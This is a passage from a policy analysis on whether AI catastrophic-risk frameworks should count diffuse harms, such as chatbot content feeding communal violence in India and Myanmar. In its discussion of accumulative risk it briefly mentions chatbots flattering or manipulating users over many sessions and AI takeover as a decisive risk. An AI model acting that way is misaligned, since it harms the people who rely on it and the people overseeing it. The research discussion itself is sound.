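The closest match is the clause on conduct that would be murder if a human did it. A person who deliberately urges others to kill can sometimes be guilty of the murder that follows, so a chatbot that called for killings with nobody overseeing it might conceivably fall under the clause. But such a call would be a serious harm on its own. The clause is least likely to apply to small content harms, such as passing on a rumour or giving a biased answer, because a human who did those things would not normally be guilty of murder.

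The exclusion for public information would apply more clearly to an AI that repeated the kidnapping rumour, which people could already find on WhatsApp, than to one that made a fake video of a kidnapping in a named village. A new video might not be "substantially similar" to anything already public.

Under the EU code, whether AI content in Myanmar would have counted as harmful manipulation depends on who was using the AI. The army's 43 hidden pages were a deliberate attempt to influence a large population, so an AI that wrote their posts would clearly qualify. If ordinary users had asked a chatbot about the Rohingya and received hostile answers, the distortion would not have been "strategic" unless someone had arranged it. The same applies to an AI-made warning forwarded by worried Indian parents.

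Even the army's campaign would not necessarily have stopped the model's release, because the tiers measure capability and the army ran its campaign in 2017 without generative AI. A developer might reasonably conclude that its model could write such posts but had not reached a tier that required stronger safeguards.

A harm that the code does not list must also have a significant effect on the EU market to count. Violence in India or Myanmar would not by itself have that effect. It could still be evidence of what the same model might do in Europe, and developers following the code are supposed to study past incidents.

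The duty to report deaths is the clause most likely to apply to both cases. It has no size threshold and is not worded to cover only deaths in the EU, though the AI Office might not expect reports about killings elsewhere. The main uncertainty is how strong the evidence must be. If nothing distinguished the deaths the AI made a difference to from the others, the chance that it made a difference to any given death would be one in ten, and the code does not specify whether that is a "reasonable likelihood". The developer would also have to find out that the AI was connected to the deaths. Provenance signals, which the AI Act has required for AI-made content since August 2026, could help investigators identify a fake video, but not a rumour that someone heard from a chatbot and repeated to a neighbour.

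The violence in India would be too small to count under OpenAI's policy. In Myanmar, total deaths would meet the policy's threshold of "thousands", but the roughly 1,000 attributable to the AI would be borderline. The death toll would probably not matter, because the company tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, none of which includes persuading civilians to support or join an army's attack. The company would have to catch the campaign through its misuse rules and its monitoring of influence operations, which do not depend on how many people might die.

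## Should catastrophic-risk frameworks count aggregate pathways?

Under most of these definitions, an AI system that accounted for a tenth of the lynchings in India or of the killings in Myanmar would not count as having contributed to a catastrophe. This could be a gap in the frameworks or a sensible limit on what they cover.

The simplest reason to call the omission of aggregate pathways a gap is that a death is equally bad however it comes about, so sixty deaths are as bad in twenty attacks as in one. There are good reasons to treat sudden disasters differently, but those reasons apply just as well to a massacre that many small content harms helped cause. Sudden disasters can overwhelm hospitals and police, and nobody gets to learn from a smaller version first, whereas regulators can notice and correct frequent small harms.

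### Weakened resilience, then a trigger

Existential risks are risks of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity never recovers. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. A decisive risk involves one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's resilience, until a trigger that society would once have survived causes it to collapse.

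Her example is set in 2040, after years of AI-made propaganda, mass surveillance and job losses. A cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their institutions start rioting, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

Communal violence could follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Years of hostile content might make people quicker to believe the worst of a neighbouring group, so that a murder that would once have led to a trial sets off a riot instead. But Kasirzadeh argues from a thought experiment about the collapse of civilisation and does not estimate how likely either kind of catastrophe is. She also leaves open how to set the thresholds at which accumulated damage becomes dangerous.

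In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. Because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, no failure was bad enough to prompt stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. If communal peace can weaken unnoticed in the same way, a few years without violence are poor evidence that a chatbot or social network is harmless.

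Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces their work and judgement, which they call "gradual disempowerment". This could happen without any violence, so evidence for it would not be evidence that small content harms lead to massacres.

Li and colleagues apply the idea of accumulation to everyday AI use. They use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use. They attribute it to safety work's focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. In their example, someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply is acceptable on its own, but over many sessions the replies may make other explanations harder to consider.

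Their main cases are flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy, so extending the argument to violence takes several more steps. They also describe a four-week trial of chatbot use that shows how hard even the early steps are to establish. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the conditions researchers assigned at random made no significant difference, so the heavy users may have been worse off for other reasons. The case for studying long-term use is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it causes harm.

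### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments took no further measures. With practical, cost-effective measures, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. False or misleading information, the risk closest to the rumours in India, had a 12.8 per cent chance without further measures and was not among the five.

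The 12.8 per cent figure is for a "catastrophic" outcome, which could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm of another kind. The study did not ask which of these the experts had in mind. The scale's example of a catastrophe from malicious content is a breakdown of society, such as civil war. Judged by deaths alone, 33 killings in India would be "substantial", the third of five levels, and at least 10,000 in Myanmar would be "severe", the fourth. The study therefore asked about something much worse than most of the cases here, and the experts might well have given higher probabilities for California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

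One expert thought a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years, because it would need "compounding factors" such as institutional collapse. This fits the cases, in which hostile content became deadly only where other conditions already existed. It also fits Kasirzadeh's account, although she would add that AI might help cause the collapse.

The percentages deserve caution. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. Of the 211 experts whose region is known, 17 were in Asia and two were in Africa, the two regions where most of the killing described so far took place. The study is decent evidence that many specialists take information risks seriously, but very weak evidence of how often such risks lead to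 communal violence.

### A share that nobody can measure

Nobody has found a natural experiment for chatbots like those created by the hills in Rwanda or the internet outages in Germany. Without one, a developer can't estimate what share of deaths to report, and a regulator couldn't check the figure.

Li and colleagues answer that difficulty in measuring a harm is not evidence that it is absent. Frameworks already cover other risks that nobody has measured. No developer knows the probability that its model will help someone kill 50 people with a pathogen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, company frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds that are usual in aviation and nuclear power. Demanding a precise figure only for communal violence would be inconsistent.

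But a developer can test before release whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, whereas no known test of a chatbot predicts a riot. The reply is a good reason to require developers to investigate aggregate pathways, but it only weakly supports making legal duties depend on an attributable share.

### Organisers, platforms and governments

On one view, a law about AI models targets the wrong people, because in every violent case someone was more directly involved in the killing than the maker of any communication tool. Commanders gave orders, neighbours recruited neighbours, platforms promoted posts and police stayed away.

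Catastrophic-risk frameworks already count attacks in which a person is a more direct cause than the AI. California, for example, treats the risk of a terrorist using a chatbot's help to make a chemical weapon as catastrophic, even though the terrorist would be far more to blame than the developer. A better way to distinguish these attacks from aggregate pathways is by how hard the chatbot's output is to get elsewhere. Refusing expert help with a weapon may stop an attack because that help is scarce, but hostile claims about a minority are so easy to find that a chatbot's refusal to repeat them may prevent very little.

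This version of the objection is strong for ordinary rumours but weaker for a chatbot that many people use to check rumours. Such a chatbot offers an apparently neutral second opinion, which is fairly scarce, and only its maker can correct the chatbot for everyone at once.

The experts in the Delphi study mostly placed responsibility with the makers of general-purpose AI and with governments, and rated users moderately responsible at most. Some disagreed. One, writing about discrimination, compared AI to a knife, whose manufacturer can prevent stabbings only by making it blunt. Another compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for the misinformation they share but platforms are the best place to intervene. Both comparisons can be right, because the party most to blame is not always the one that can prevent the most harm.

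### Fifty deaths among a billion users

Without a single-incident rule, a threshold of 50 deaths needs a time limit, since almost any popular product will eventually contribute to 50 deaths. Even 50 deaths a year may be too low a threshold. For a chatbot with a billion users, that is one death a year for every 20 million users.

Nobody could detect such a small effect in national statistics. Suppose that communal violence kills 10,000 people a year worldwide. If the deaths were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about 100 in either direction (the square root of 10,000). Real deaths cluster in massacres, so the variation would be much larger. A developer therefore couldn't show whether it had crossed the line.

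The threshold might also penalise a system that saves lives. If a chatbot contributes to 60 deaths a year by repeating rumours and prevents 200 by debunking them, it exceeds the threshold, yet withdrawing it would lead to 140 more deaths a year. Lawmakers don't usually accept lives saved elsewhere as an excuse for a product that helps someone build a bomb. With diffuse harm, though, the good and bad effects come from the same feature, so it makes little sense to count only the bad ones.

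Companies have a practical reason to prefer narrow definitions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which concentrates on cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". The worry about spreading efforts too widely is sensible if the same small team has to handle every risk.

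The best reply is that meeting one of the American definitions mostly triggers reporting duties, not a ban. A law could also set a higher threshold for diffuse harm and subtract the deaths that a system prevents. These changes would make the rule fairer, but subtracting prevented deaths would make it depend on a second number that can't be measured.

### Warnings that look like rumours

A message that armed men are gathering near a mosque could start a panic or save the people inside. It may be impossible to tell from the text whether the message is true, and the people in danger can't wait for a fact-check. Someone who describes an atrocity against their own group may make readers angry enough to seek revenge, but the world needs to hear about atrocities.

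A filter would make many mistakes because dangerous messages are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 messages about a tense situation is dangerous, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also blocks 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would stop 90 dangerous ones and almost 10,000 legitimate ones. Most of the legitimate ones would be ordinary conversation, but blocking even a few warnings could lead to more deaths than the filter prevents.

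Nobody seems to have counted how often moderation suppresses warnings of violence, so the size of this harm is as uncertain as the benefit. A company under legal pressure would still probably block too much, because it could be blamed for a death that followed a hostile answer but probably not for one that followed a refusal.

Developers can count aggregate pathways without blocking individual messages. They can correct a bias that appears across thousands of answers, or undo a bad change to a model's instructions, without restricting what people discuss. Forwarding limits also apply regardless of a message's content. Li and colleagues recommend matching the safeguard to the mechanism, and they want stronger evidence for more restrictive measures. They also warn that detecting harmful patterns can require sensitive conversation histories, so the search for accumulated harm must not be used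 to justify unlimited surveillance.

### Effects that testing one model can't show

Some of the difficulty comes from examining a single product for a problem that arises across a population. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that wide deployment of AI has combined effects that developers cannot predict by evaluating one model. They call these diffusion effects. One example is a monoculture, in which one or a few models become so dominant that a subtle flaw in them is everywhere. Another is a cascading failure, in which many AI agents interact in a system such as a financial market and small errors compound.

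They propose supervising the companies that run the models and how AI agents interact, while continuing to test individual models. They also want to help society withstand and recover from shocks, and suggest that developers work with social scientists and platform companies to understand the effects of wide deployment. But they admit that it is hard to establish what diffusion effects are occurring now, let alone forecast them.

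Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which makes models and could benefit if attention moved away from them. But they also recommend more scrutiny of companies, and their point about monoculture is sound regardless of who makes it. Their paper is mainly about other ways AI systems gain abilities after training, though. It covers diffusion only briefly and does not discuss communal violence.

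Vredenburgh identifies a related problem with the precautionary principle, which is roughly that decision-makers should avoid a choice with a suitably high chance of very serious harm. Each decision to deploy one more AI system may add too little risk to warrant caution, while all the decisions together add enough. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge the decisions individually or together, so two careful regulators could apply it to the same facts and reach opposite conclusions.

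A death threshold has this weakness too. If five companies' chatbots each contribute to 15 deaths in a year, the total is 75, but under a 50-death threshold applied to each developer separately, none of this would count as a catastrophe.

### Three ways to assign the job

Lawmakers could add aggregate pathways to existing catastrophic-risk frameworks, set up a separate system to monitor them, or leave them to the people who already deal with platforms and riots.

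| Design | Who measures what | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Same thresholds | Each developer estimates the deaths its model may contribute to | A forecast or actual toll above the legal number |
| Separate account | Developers report use and bias; independent researchers track attitudes and attacks | A marked change, or a yearly total well above the expected level |
| Platform and public-order policy | Platforms track posts and their reach; police record threats and attacks | Unlawful posts, calls to attack, crowds forming |

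Applying the same thresholds to aggregate pathways would treat all deaths alike and use existing reporting rules. California and New York would have to drop or loosen the single-incident rule and add violence between groups to their lists of causes. But this design depends entirely on an estimate that developers can't make. It would probably fail by triggering on every popular chatbot or, if developers may use their own judgement, on none.

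A narrower version is more promising. The law could state that one identifiable change to a model, such as a faulty update, counts as the incident, and add up the deaths from all the attacks that resulted from it. The change would have a date and a responsible company, and investigators could compare the days before and after it. The definition would still exclude slow, steady bias.

### Keeping a separate account

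Kasirzadeh favours central control for decisive risks, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of monitoring bodies for accumulative ones. Each body would watch one part of society and share what it found, much as financial regulators track risks across banks. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also separates the two, recommending sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that accumulate slowly, and thresholds set before deployment for harm that is hard to reverse. Communal violence partly fits both categories, because hostility may build up slowly but nobody can reverse a massacre. Monitoring would therefore have to lead to action well before anyone died.

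Yearly totals alone would be misleading. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that a raw count of incidents depends on how often people report them, how much people use AI, and how much harm each use does. Suppose that reported attacks involving a chatbot rise from 20 to 60 in a year. If use has doubled and journalists now report 60 per cent of cases instead of 40, those two changes explain the whole increase, and the chatbot is no more dangerous per use than before. The framework therefore estimates use and harm separately. Its worked example is self-harm after conversations with chatbots, where the link between user and victim is much simpler than in a riot.

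Researchers could look for the shift in attitudes directly with population surveys. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, they would need about 1,600 people in each of two survey rounds. A country could afford that, but doing the same in each of 700 districts would take more than a million interviews per round. Because many other things change attitudes, researchers would still need to compare heavy users with light ones, or places that received a faulty update with places that didn't.

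They would also need to know who had used which AI systems. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that health surveys routinely ask about AI use, as they already do about diet and screen time, and compares independent research on AI to the monitoring of medicines after sale. It adds that people are exposed to AI even when they don't use it, which matters because someone may hear a chatbot's answer from a neighbour. AI companies own the records that would make this research much easier.

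Researchers could get a faster signal by searching what people post about AI. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that automatically sorts public accounts of harm from AI, to help researchers notice a new kind of harm before it reaches incident databases. This would help with a conspicuous fault such as Grok's in July 2025, but much less with a slight bias, because people rarely complain about an answer that agrees with them, and the victims of a mob don't know what the attackers asked a chatbot.

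A sensible trigger would be a marked change, such as a jump in hostile answers about one group after an update, or a rise in attacks where people use a system most. The developer would first have to investigate and, if the pattern held, either undo the change or submit to an independent audit. Li and colleagues suggest letting users report a whole sequence of answers without picking out one offending sentence, which would suit this design well.

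The separate account could fail in the countries that need it most. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents. A country with weak policing and a history of massacres is also unlikely to have excellent social statistics. In Myanmar the army did most of the killing, so a detailed map of which districts feared the Rohingya would have been useful to the perpetrators. Outside researchers would have to hold such data and keep it coarse enough not to expose the people it is meant to protect.

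Another risk is that developers file their reports and nobody acts on them. So even a design without a death threshold needs someone with the power to order an audit.

### Leaving it to platforms and the police

People who work on platforms and public order already have many of the right tools, such as forwarding limits and early police deployment. The evidence that these tools reduce violence is patchy, but it is better than the evidence for any safeguard inside an AI model. The tools also work whether a person or a machine made the content, so investigators don't have to prove that a video came from AI before they respond to it.

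The best argument against changing the frameworks at all is that better policing might stop a riot whatever started it. If it can, a government with a limited budget should probably pay for better policing before a study of chatbots.

Existing policy mostly responds to visible things, such as an illegal post or a crowd. A private answer from a chatbot has no audience to report it. Rules for platforms that host users' posts don't obviously cover it, and police would learn of its effects only after somebody acted on it. Platforms can also miss a gradual change in what people read, as Facebook did with the Stop the Steal groups. Public-order policing also can't be relied on where the government itself takes part in the violence.

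Developers would have little reason to look for the problem under this arrangement, because no law would require it. A modest separate requirement to account for aggregate harm therefore seems worthwhile even where platforms and police do their jobs well. The least burdensome part would be a duty to record every change to a chatbot's instructions and, before releasing the new version, to test its answers about vulnerable groups in all the languages its users speak. Developers would not have to estimate deaths or surveil users to do this.
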